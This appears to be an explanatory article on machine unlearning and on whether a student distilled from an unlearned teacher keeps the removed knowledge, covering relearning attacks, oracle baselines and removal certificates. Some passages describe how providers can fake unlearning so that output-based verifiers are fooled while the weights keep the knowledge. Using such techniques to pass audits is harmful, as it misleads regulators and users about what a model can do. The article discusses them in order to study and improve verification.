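# Whether a Model Distilled from an Unlearned Teacher Inherits Its Knowledge Removal

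## Unlearning, distillation and removal certificates

Machine unlearning is a family of methods that aim to remove knowledge from a trained AI model without training a new model from scratch. Knowledge distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. Developers use unlearning because large language models pick up private, copyrighted or dangerous material from the web text they train on. They distil mostly to save money, since a smaller model costs less to run. A developer who unlearns and then distils will probably have tested the removal on the unlearned model, called the teacher, but people will use the model that imitates it, called the student. The student may still have the knowledge that was removed from the teacher, and tests on the teacher may not be enough to rule this out.

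### Deleting data and removing a capability

The term "unlearning" dates to 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang described systems that could forget particular data and everything derived from them. Much of the early work was motivated by privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In this setting, a person whose records were used to train a model asks the developer to undo their effect. Ideally, the developer would retrain the model without those records, but that is too expensive for a large model, so an unlearning algorithm edits the existing model to approximate the result of retraining.

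Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition. Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, S the records to delete and U the unlearning algorithm. For every set R of possible model weights,

Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random and gives slightly different weights each time. When ε and δ are small, even someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell whether the developer retrained or unlearned.

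A model can meet this standard and still know a good deal about the deleted material. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset of shapes from which a developer deletes two circles and a star. A model retrained on the rest still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong. That is the right outcome for a privacy request, but it would be a failure for dangerous knowledge, because a developer who wants a model to know nothing about weaponising a pathogen needs to remove the whole subject, and the documents listed for deletion are only samples of it. Triantafillou and colleagues call the privacy task "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the wider aim, a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on any example of the subject, listed or not. The two coincide only when the list includes every example, which the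 researchers accept may be impossible in practice.

Distillation research has mostly concerned the wider aim of removing a capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the main terms. The reference model is the original, with both the wanted and the unwanted knowledge. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep; neither has to be a subset of the training data. The oracle is a model trained from scratch on data with the unwanted material filtered out. In one experiment, the reference model is a small language model trained on English and Korean web text, Korean is the capability to remove, and the oracle has the same architecture but is trained only on the English text. An oracle is affordable at that size. For a commercial model, it would mean filtering the whole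 training corpus and paying for a second training run, so the standard that the definitions rely on is usually missing in practice.

### Suppression and removal

A model may fail every question on a subject because its weights hold nothing about it, or because training taught it not to produce answers that its weights still hold. The second case is suppression. Removal is a stronger condition, requiring that the weights give the model no advantage in relearning the knowledge over a model that never had it. *Position* (2026), a paper against the loose use of the word "unlearning", draws much the same distinction. It does not count teaching a model to refuse questions, or making a particular string less likely, as unlearning.

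Most current unlearning methods appear to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and sorted it by depth, from suppressed behaviour through weakened internal representations to true forgetting. They define true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and none of the method families they reviewed reached it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran recovery attacks on image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one class of pictures. Under attack, models unlearned by gradient ascent or by influence functions (estimates of how much each training example shaped the weights) behaved quite differently from a retrained model, although plain fine-tuning held up better. They conclude that the quality of forgetting depends on both how the model performs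 now and how readily it relearns.

The relearning attack turns that idea into a test. An evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on forget-set data and measures its performance on the removed subject as training goes on, then does the same to an oracle. The evidence is the gap between the two curves, since any capable model will learn Korean from enough Korean text and its final performance is therefore weak evidence. Lee and colleagues run the attack for 500 steps at several learning rates and report the worst case, which is the highest performance any run has reached by a given step. They chose fine-tuning because earlier work had repeatedly found it among the most effective ways to restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. It is also a realistic threat wherever a developer publishes the weights.

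In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that some recovery attacks are strong enough to force out text that the model never learned, so an audit should include strings that could not have been in the training data. They also want controls that separate relearning a topic from relearning a sentence pattern. With those controls in place, fast recovery shows that the knowledge was still there. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was removed, because it shows only that one attack, with its particular data and budget, did not find any.

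### Three unlearning methods

Lee and colleagues make their teachers with three methods. Each method starts from the reference model and changes its weights to satisfy one goal on the forget set and another on the retain set.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimises the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss, which makes the model worse on forget examples while keeping it good on retain examples. Both losses are cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct next word. Raising the forget loss can also damage the model's general ability to write.

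Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to be uncertain on forget examples rather than wrong. It pushes the model's probabilities on those examples towards uniformity, so that every possible next word is about equally likely, and applies the ordinary training loss to retain examples.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, at chosen layers. It pushes them towards a random direction on forget examples and keeps them close to the original model's activations on retain examples. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, while largely preserving its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

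These differences affect distillation because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. On the removed subject, a successful MaxEnt teacher gives nearly uniform probabilities, while a GradDiff teacher may give probabilities that steer the student away from the right answer. RMU sets no direct target for the outputs.

### How distillation works

Distillation begins with transfer data, the inputs on which the student will imitate the teacher. For a language model, these are passages of text, which the model reads as tokens (words or fragments of words). The teacher processes each passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. These full sets of probabilities are called soft labels. A developer can instead keep only the tokens the teacher produced, called hard labels, and must do so when a commercial service returns only text. The student then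 processes the same passages, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the labels.

With soft labels the usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the passage so far is "The cat sat on the":

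| Token | Teacher P | Student Q | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0851 |

Training changes the student's weights in whatever direction shrinks the total. If the student's probabilities move to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the divergence falls to about 0.001. If the developer had kept only the hard label "mat", the target would be probability 1 on that token, the initial penalty would be −ln 0.50, or about 0.69, and this example would push the student's probability for it past 0.70 towards 1. The student could still learn the teacher's 70/20/10 split from hard labels, but only from many sampled completions. A single soft label provides that split, along with the teacher's relative ranking of tokens that it would almost never produce. When the teacher is an unlearned model, some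 of those tokens may belong to the subject that the developer tried to remove.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the passages and the teacher scores them token by token, so the transfer data change as the student improves.

The KL formula constrains what the student outputs on the transfer data but not what else its weights hold, so the student's initial weights matter. A fresh student starts from random weights drawn independently of the teacher's, while a warm-started student starts from the weights of the teacher or some other trained model. In Lee and colleagues' main result, fresh students relearned the removed capability much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did.

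### What a removal certificate would cover

A knowledge-removal certificate would be an evaluator's statement that a particular model lacks specified knowledge, to a stated standard of evidence. To be useful, it would have to define the subject, describe the attacks and their budgets, name the comparison model, and identify the exact weights tested. Xu and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring a proof whose assumptions cover the model, the data and the domain in question. In their view, passing a set of tests supports a claim only for the conditions and times tested.

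Zhang and colleagues describe "certified unlearning", in which a developer fine-tunes the model on the retained data with added noise and obtains a statistical guarantee similar to the definition above. But the guarantee covers a list of deleted records. It does not establish that the model lacks knowledge of a subject, because the model may still learn about that subject from the remaining data.

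A certificate applies narrowly because small changes to a model can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, a common way to save memory that rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Its experiments cover only multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, but rounding is about as mild a change as a developer can make. Xu and colleagues therefore want new tests after any later fine-tuning or merging of models. They also separate claims about a model from claims about a system, since a chatbot whose weights contain no knowledge of a subject can still look it up in a connected database. A student differs from its teacher much more than a rounded copy does, because all its weights may be different and it often has a different number of them.

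As of late 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to issue removal certificates. The nearest schemes are in data protection, and they certify something else. Under the UK GDPR, organisations receive certificates for specific processing activities, according to *Certification schemes*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. The international standards body ISO had a standard on privacy protection in AI, ISO/IEC 27091, at the final-draft stage in July 2026. It offers organisations guidance on managing risk. It is less clear whether the US standards agency NIST, the national AI safety institutes or the code of practice under the EU's AI Act will take up removal certificates.

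European privacy regulators do not yet treat unlearning as reliable enough to certify. In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) writes that technological progress might bring unlearning that can guarantee deletion, which could then replace output filters or retraining. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, raises the legal objection that filters suppress personal data without removing it from the weights.

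Researchers have begun to propose evidence that a developer could hand over to show that data was removed. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much less likely a response is under the unlearned model than under the original, and ask whether that drop separates the deleted data from the retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested combined a clear separation with good forgetting, good retention and resistance to attackers trying to detect what had been deleted. Their remedy deliberately trains the unlearned model to show the separation, then generates answers from the original model and rejects those that the audit statistic flags. The audit scores are excellent, but the deployed system still uses the original weights, which never lost the data, so such a score cannot serve as evidence of removal.

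A certificate for a student model would have to rule out three possible sources of the removed knowledge. The student's starting weights may already contain it if they come from a model that once had it. The teacher's outputs on the removed subject may reveal part of it, even when the teacher seems to lack it. The teacher's outputs on unrelated data may also transmit it, since students can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

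## Why matching an unlearned model's outputs does not clear old weights

With an ordinary unlearned teacher, it is hard to tell whether a student's forbidden knowledge came from its starting weights or from the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues separated the two by using an oracle as the teacher, a model that never saw the forbidden material and so cannot pass it on. Any head start the student still has after distillation must come from its starting weights.

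### The oracle-matching experiment

The experiment has a language setting and an arithmetic setting. The language setting uses the English–Korean reference model and its English-only oracle. Each has 100 million parameters and uses a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2 architecture. The reference model trained on about 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean.

The arithmetic models have 300 million parameters. Unlearning should remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The researchers generated the problems, some as equations and some as short word problems, and mixed them with English text. The reference model and the oracle each trained for 1,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens, but the oracle got extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

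In each setting, Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's soft labels, one starting from the reference model and the other from random weights. Both students had the same architecture, teacher, transfer data and KL loss. The transfer data included the removed subject, so in the language setting both students were trained on Korean passages and learned to reproduce the oracle's poor predictions for them. By the end of training, every student's KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

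This setup favors output matching about as much as any could. The warm-started student had a perfect example to copy, the oracle, and copied it over a full pass through the training data. A developer who unlearns a commercial model has no oracle and usually makes a brief adjustment with a small forget set.

Lee and colleagues then ran their 500-step relearning attack on each model, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. In the language setting, the attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's original training. In the arithmetic setting, it used about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division problems mixed with English.

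The warm-started students regained the removed knowledge quickly. The fresh students relearned slowly, at nearly the same pace as the oracle. This pattern held at every learning rate and for the strongest attack. Lee and colleagues plot the speeds as curves and give no ratio between them, so the gap is hard to quantify. The slower models do still relearn, and even the arithmetic oracle reaches about 50% under this attack.

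The fresh student is the important control. It was trained on the same Korean text and copied the same teacher as the warm-started student, but neither gave it a visible head start. Both students also had nearly the same outputs before the attack, which leaves the starting weights as the explanation for the difference in speed.

### A toy model with a gate

An invented example shows how two models can give the same answers and relearn at very different speeds. Take the model

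f(x) = g × (w·x)

where x is a list of 1,000 input numbers, w is a list of 1,000 weights, and w·x multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results. The single number g acts as a gate. After training, g is 1 and w holds everything the model knows about its task.

Suppose the developer "unlearns" the task by setting g to 0. The model now outputs 0 for every input. A fresh model in which g is 1 and all 1,000 entries of w are 0 does the same, so no one can tell the two models apart by their outputs.

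An attacker then gives each model one example whose correct answer is 4. In the silenced model, w·x still equals 4, so the attacker only has to solve g × 4 = 4. Setting the gate g to 1 restores the whole model, including its answers to inputs the attacker never showed it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/16 makes the same change in one step. The squared error ½(4 − 4g)² has a slope of −16 with respect to g when g is 0, so the step moves g exactly to 1. The slope with respect to every entry of w is zero because it contains g as a factor, so w does not change.

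For the fresh model, the same example supplies one equation in 1,000 unknowns. Fitting it changes w along one direction and leaves the other 999 alone. If the inputs are random, with no preferred direction, and the attacker always makes the smallest change to w that fits the examples so far, the average squared error on new inputs falls as follows:

| Examples seen | Error left in silenced model | Error left in fresh model |
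|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Large networks have no single gate of this kind, and ordinary unlearning spreads its changes over many weights, but some real cases come close. A classifier has one output unit for each class, and *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports that a model with one class's unit deleted passes every output test, even though its hidden layers are unchanged. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider could fake unlearning this way on purpose. Its attacks, including ODR-Gate, change the model's responses but not its internal representations, and verifiers that look at outputs accept the result as unlearning.

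### What output tests miss

Two models with the same outputs can hold different knowledge, so testing outputs alone cannot settle whether a developer has removed something. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that an unlearned model can agree exactly with a retrained one on every output for a dataset and still represent the data differently inside, sometimes in a way that a linear function of the activations can detect. The theorem shows only that such pairs of models can exist. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training can produce two models that behave almost identically but relearn at very different speeds.

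This is a problem for a common way of grading unlearning methods, which measures how close the unlearned model's outputs are to an oracle's. Lee and colleagues' warm-started students would have scored nearly perfectly on this measure. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) audited it on small and mid-sized open models, retraining a matched oracle for comparison, and found that models can get better scores for retaining residual knowledge.

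A relearning attack can find the difference because it changes the weights and measures how the model responds. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, reduce the attack to one number. They fine-tune the model on the forget set for K steps and add up how far its error remains above the lowest achievable error:

delay = Σ [error after t steps − lowest achievable error], for t = 0 to K

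A low total means fast relearning. In the toy example, if the starting error counts as 1 and the attacker adds one example per step, the silenced model scores 1 and the fresh model about 500. But a model that starts badly wrong on the forget set can build up a large total before it has relearned much, and Tran and Woo's own upper bound on the delay grows with the starting error. The total is easiest to interpret when the models start from the same outputs, as Lee and colleagues' students nearly did.

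### Lee's case against cheap unlearning

Bruce Lee, first author on the oracle-matching work, offers an explanation in his personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In his account, training compresses the data into weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours instead of each capability being stored separately. When a developer suppresses one of those behaviours, the structure behind it stays. Fine-tuning can then restore the behaviour easily, because it only needs to reconnect inputs and outputs to that structure.

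The training loss in the oracle-matching experiment fits this account. Once the student's outputs match the oracle's, the KL divergence and its gradient are near zero, so further training barely changes the weights, even if they still hold the old knowledge.

Lee draws the much stronger conclusion that robust unlearning with little compute is likely impossible in today's dense networks. If robust removal means rebuilding shared structure, the compute required should grow with how much of that structure has to change. He suspects that no method will achieve both goals and writes that "the goal itself may be incoherent". He thinks the alternatives that work are never learning the material, or damaging the weights enough to destroy the structure and then restoring the wanted abilities by distillation.

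He has no formal argument for this. He thinks heavy damage is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, so a developer would still have to run relearning attacks afterwards. He accepts that suppression that takes little compute may be enough where nobody is going to attack the weights. He also says developers could train models from the start to make later removal possible, for example with gradient routing, which confines a chosen subject to a designated part of the network.

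The experiment supports a narrower claim, that training a model on outputs leaves the old knowledge easy to recover. It did not test methods that choose which internal directions or weights to change, and several groups reported in 2026 that such methods resist relearning even without distillation.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, started by asking why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on forget-set text and broke them down into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the model along those directions, and a relearning attack often reverses more than 90% of the shift.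 Changes along the minor directions last longer. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that an attack reverses after T steps is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), strips the dominant directions out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes towards the minor ones.

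To test it, they unlearned a whole forget set, let the attacker fine-tune on 80% of it, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. The two parts share very little information, so correct answers on the held-out part are hard to explain by the attack data. This partly makes up for the lack of an oracle. The questions in the table have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
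|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking is a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The best combination left little for the attacker to recover and barely reduced general knowledge, with MMLU scores of 64.7% and 64.5% against 65.1% for the original. MCU does not account for all of this result. When added to RMU without CIR, it lowered post-attack accuracy on the cybersecurity questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

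Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), two of whom developed CIR, took its filtering further in *RepSelect*. They compared where unlearning methods and attackers change the weights. The 50 most dominant directions held 34% of the analysed weight change from a fine-tuning attacker and 33% to 41% of that from standard unlearning methods, so both were changing the weights in the same place. For RepSelect, the share was about 6%. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect still reduced the probability of the unwanted answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who only fine-tuned. Sondej et al. conclude that robust forgetting is achievable, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's prediction.

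Lee's idea that the weights need heavy damage also looks too crude. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that the total distance the weights move poorly predicts how much knowledge an attack brings back (rank correlation −0.36). A score for whether the changes fall on weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set predicted this much better (−0.78). Their own method sets such weights to zero. Unlike the other two groups, they also compared their results with a model that had never seen the forget set. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of invented facts, their most aggressive setting averaged 0.085 after attack on a measure of how readily a model reproduces the forgotten text. The model that had never seen the facts scored 0.072, and RMU scored 0.525.

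That near-match came with a loss of general ability, which averaged 0.444 after attack for the pruned model and 0.591 for the comparison model. The benchmark may also make the method look better than it is. Developers of such benchmarks insert the facts by fine-tuning, and Sondej and colleagues avoid these benchmarks because removing inserted knowledge may look more robust than removing what a model learned in its original training. On real cybersecurity questions with a 14-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' pruning resisted an attack that used only retain data, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

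Together, these results make it hard to argue that robust unlearning with little compute is impossible in general, but they do not show that it works against an attack like Lee and colleagues'. The attack on RepSelect made ten passes over 250 to 447 examples, depending on the dataset, while the attack on the Korean models used 4,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each. The targets also differ. If Lee and colleagues are right about shared structure, a few hundred hazardous facts should be much easier to remove than a language that made up half of the training data. A direct test would apply RepSelect or MCU to the Korean model, where an oracle is available, and run the full 8-million-token attack on both the unlearned model and the oracle.

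Even if RepSelect or MCU passed, that would not show that output matching removes knowledge. Both methods control which internal directions change, while training a student only to copy a teacher's outputs does not. If a developer starts the student from weights that still hold the removed knowledge, that knowledge may remain even if the teacher is perfect. The fresh students avoided this problem, but they learned from an oracle, and a developer will normally have only an unlearned model.

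## Distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised student

Lee and colleagues' main experiment replaces the oracle with a teacher that a developer could make in practice. They call the procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. They first suppress the unwanted knowledge in the reference model with an ordinary unlearning method. They then train a student with the same architecture but random starting weights to match the unlearned model's outputs. Finally, they compare the student with its teacher and the oracle under a relearning attack.

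### Making the teachers

The unlearning step is short. In the language task, GradDiff and MaxEnt each ran for 100 steps on batches of four passages, and RMU ran for 500 steps. In the arithmetic task, GradDiff and MaxEnt needed only 10 steps, on batches of 40 problems. For language, the labelled examples were less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method and kept the one that best balanced removing the unwanted ability against keeping the wanted one.

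Before unlearning, the language model had a cross-entropy loss of 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean, where lower is better. The arithmetic model solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of multiplication and division problems. The table gives both models' results on these measures after unlearning. Ranges cover all eight learning rates, and the arithmetic GradDiff row shows the setting with the widest gap between the two scores.

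| Task and measure | Method | Wanted ability | Removed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, loss | GradDiff | 4.99–5.08 | 30.6–35.1 |
| Language, loss | MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.4 |
| Language, loss | RMU | 5.46–9.85 | 7.3–11.3 |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | GradDiff | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

The three kinds of teacher differ widely in their Korean loss. The models use the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and a model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. The MaxEnt teacher is very close to this level on Korean, as the method intends. The GradDiff teacher's loss is above 30, which is far worse than guessing. It typically gives the correct Korean token a probability below one in ten trillion, so its labels push a student firmly away from the right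 answer. RMU suppressed Korean less than the other two and damaged English at every learning rate.

In arithmetic, GradDiff was also very sensitive to the learning rate. At 0.000007, the model still solved 83% of the multiplication and division problems. At 0.000008 it solved 1.5%, and at 0.00002 its score on addition and subtraction had also fallen, to 18%.

### Six students under attack

Lee and colleagues trained each student for as many steps as the corresponding pretrained model, using the teacher's soft labels as targets and KL divergence as the loss. They then ran the same 500-step attack as in the oracle-matching experiment.

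In all six combinations of method and task, the student relearned the removed ability more slowly than its unlearned teacher. This was true for both the strongest attack at each step and the average across learning rates. Some students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. The student of the RMU arithmetic teacher resisted relearning least, but still clearly more than its teacher. As with the oracle-matching results, Lee and colleagues publish only curves, so there is no exact figure for how much distillation helped in each case.

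In the paper's introduction, Lee and colleagues write that the students relearn at rates comparable to an oracle's, but in the results section they limit this to some cases. In the final version (NeurIPS 2025), they write that distillation "transfers behaviors while leaving latent capabilities behind". The results best support this claim when each student is compared with its own teacher, whose outputs are similar to the student's at the start of the attack.

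The comparison with the oracle is harder to interpret, because the oracle was never trained to be uniformly uncertain about Korean or to avoid the right word. A student distilled from a GradDiff teacher starts with a very high Korean loss, which then has further to fall. If its curve stays above the oracle's for a while, the high starting loss may be part of the reason. The oracle-matching experiment did not have this problem, since both of its students began with nearly the oracle's outputs.

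In the post that accompanied the paper, Lee and colleagues compare the student to a pupil who learns no algebra because the teacher pretends not to know it. Lee gives a more technical explanation, which he labels speculative, in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. On this account, neural networks are good at interpolating between their training examples. A randomly initialised student builds its internal structure only from the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs show only the permitted behaviour, the student learns to interpolate only within that behaviour. A hidden capability may lie outside that range, and the student has no inherited structure that would help it acquire the capability.

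This explanation depends on the teacher's outputs showing only permitted behaviour, and Lee and colleagues describe a case where distillation failed. They trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used unlearning to remove its ability to tell stories involving trees. They then distilled it into a small student, but a relearning attack on the student succeeded. They mention this result only in a footnote to the post and give no figures. It still matters because trees in stories, which appear in the same sentences as everything else, are much more like a typical removal target than Korean is.

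### The removed subject in the transfer data

The student does not learn Korean, even though half of its transfer data is Korean. Lee and colleagues distilled on the same data that they had used to train the reference model, so the arithmetic students' training also included multiplication and division problems throughout. It is unclear how many, because the paper's hyperparameter tables list arithmetic as a quarter of the mix for pretraining and three-quarters for distillation, although the text describes the data as the same.

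Distillation changes the training target even when the text is the same. Suppose a passage contains "7 × 8 = 56". In ordinary pretraining, the target after the equals sign is "56", and the model learns a multiplication fact. In distillation from an ideal MaxEnt teacher, the target is a nearly even spread over all 256,000 tokens, which gives "56" a probability of about 0.0004% and trains the student to predict every token as about equally likely.

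The student still processes the answer "56" as context for later predictions, but the loss never rewards it for predicting that answer. To match the teacher, it only has to recognise a multiplication problem and spread out its probabilities. The fresh student in the oracle-matching experiment also processed Korean text throughout its training, yet it relearned slowly, which suggests that this kind of exposure transfers little of the removed knowledge.

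A developer who distils a commercial model may well leave the removed subject out of the transfer data, as a precaution or because the data are a general mixture that hardly touches it. The data then lack the passages on which the teacher's unlearning has its clearest effect, so nothing trains the student to be uninformative on the subject. Whatever the student learns about it comes from the teacher's labels on neighbouring text.

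In preliminary experiments, Lee and colleagues filtered the transfer data instead of unlearning the teacher. This worked with English and Korean but failed with TinyStories, where the student still performed well on the filtered-out subject. They think the results differed because of how similar the contexts of the retained and filtered text are. A model assigns almost no probability to a Korean word after an English passage, but in a story about a picnic it can assign substantial probability to "tree" even when the next word is "blanket".

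Addie Foote, the paper's second author, gave another example in the discussion below the post. A company has data centres in two places, and the developer wants the student to learn about the public one but not the secret one. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret site but keeps one that gives the public site's location. Given the start of that sentence, the teacher assigns high probability to both places, so the student learns both, although the secret site's name appears nowhere in its data. Unlearning the teacher first should lower the probability it assigns to the secret site, if the unlearning also works on sentences about the public one.

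None of the six main results covers an unlearned teacher with transfer data that leave out the removed subject. In the closest test, on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues distilled on a mixture of 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia articles, 29% synthetic chatbot conversations and 1% questions and answers based on Wikipedia. They did not deliberately add hazardous material to it. But their student was not randomly initialised, so the test cannot show what a randomly initialised student would have learned.

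### Why the oracle reaches 50%

Lee pointed out in the discussion of the post that the arithmetic oracle reaches about 50% under the relearning attack. A score at that level therefore does not by itself show that a model kept any old knowledge.

The score is less surprising because the attack largely teaches multiplication and division facts, and there are few of them to learn. Multiplication problems use whole numbers from 1 to 20, which makes 400 possible products, and the division problems reverse them, so there are about 800 facts. The attack runs for 500 steps with 15 sequences at a time. Even if only a quarter of those sequences contain multiplication or division, and each contains a single problem, the attack uses nearly 1,900 problems, or more than two for each fact. The 500,000 test problems are separate from the training problems, but they must draw on the same 800 facts, sometimes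 with different names and objects in a word problem.

The oracle also starts out knowing how to read a word problem, how numbers are written, and how to add and subtract. An untrained network has none of this knowledge and would probably learn multiplication more slowly. That would make it a misleading baseline, because a developer who removes multiplication wants the model to keep its other abilities, including those that make multiplication easier to learn.

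Lee and colleagues use a ratio that takes the baseline into account when they measure students made from partly noised weights, and it works equally well for fresh ones:

robustness = (teacher's score − student's score) / (teacher's score − oracle's score)

All three scores are measured after the attack. A result of 0 means that the student relearned as much as its teacher, and 1 means that it relearned only as much as the oracle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher ends at 90%, the student at 60% and the oracle at 50%. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, so distillation has closed three-quarters of the gap even though the student still scores 60%. If the oracle had ended at 10%, the same student score would give a ratio of only 0.375.

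The ratio has weaknesses too. It becomes unstable when the teacher and the oracle end the attack with similar scores, as they would after an attack long enough for every model to learn the whole times table. It also requires an oracle, and it doesn't measure speed unless the evaluator calculates it at several points during the attack.

### Conditions the experiment leaves out

The largest of these models had 300 million parameters, and the language models were weak even for their size. The reference model's English loss of 4.94 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 140 tokens at every step. A stronger teacher would have far more knowledge to leak, and its predictions on neighbouring subjects would be more informative.

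The subjects were also unusually easy to separate. English and Korean use different scripts, and Lee and colleagues knew which training passages belonged to which language. Given the TinyStories failure, the results may not extend to subjects without such a clear boundary, such as hazardous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology.

Lee and colleagues used a teacher and student with the same number of parameters, whereas developers usually distil to get a smaller model. A smaller student might make the removal more thorough, because it has less room for anything it does not need in order to match the teacher. It might also copy the suppression poorly, because it cannot match all of the teacher's outputs well. They did not test either possibility.

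The researchers did test removing hazardous knowledge from a realistic model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, but the student in that test started from a shrunken copy of the unlearned teacher's weights. A randomly initialised student would have had to learn everything from the transfer data, and the researchers could train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the original.

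The amount of computing required is a serious obstacle. In the small experiments, distilling into a randomly initialised student took about as much computing as training the oracle. The method does reduce labelling, since the developer needs to identify only a small sample of the unwanted material rather than every instance in the training data. A commenter on the post had expected distillation to need about a tenth of the computing. Lee and colleagues guessed at two reasons it needed more. They had left the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply peaked the labels are, at its default value of 1, and other values might make distillation faster. They may also have stopped pretraining early, which would understate the computing needed to train the oracle.

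A fresh student's weights should be independent of the reference model's. Lee and colleagues call the student "randomly initialized" but don't report the seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws. They used seed 42 for sampling and shuffling data. If one seed also set the starting weights of both models, the student started with the same weights as the reference model, since the two share an architecture.

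Those weights would contain no Korean, because they predate all training. Whether teacher and student shared a seed matters because of subliminal learning, in which traits pass through unrelated data. Lee writes in his essay that this happens only when the two models share a starting point. If the seeds matched, the students resisted relearning even though hidden transfer was possible, which would be reassuring. If they did not match, the experiment covers only the safer case. A developer cannot tell from the paper whether they matched.

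The paper describes repeat runs with different seeds for its partly noised students and for the hazardous-knowledge test, but not for these six comparisons. Some unlearning methods give quite different results depending on the seed used to train the original model, so the ranking of GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU could change in a second run. Chance is less likely to explain the students' advantage over their teachers, which appeared in all six comparisons.

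### Replications and criticism

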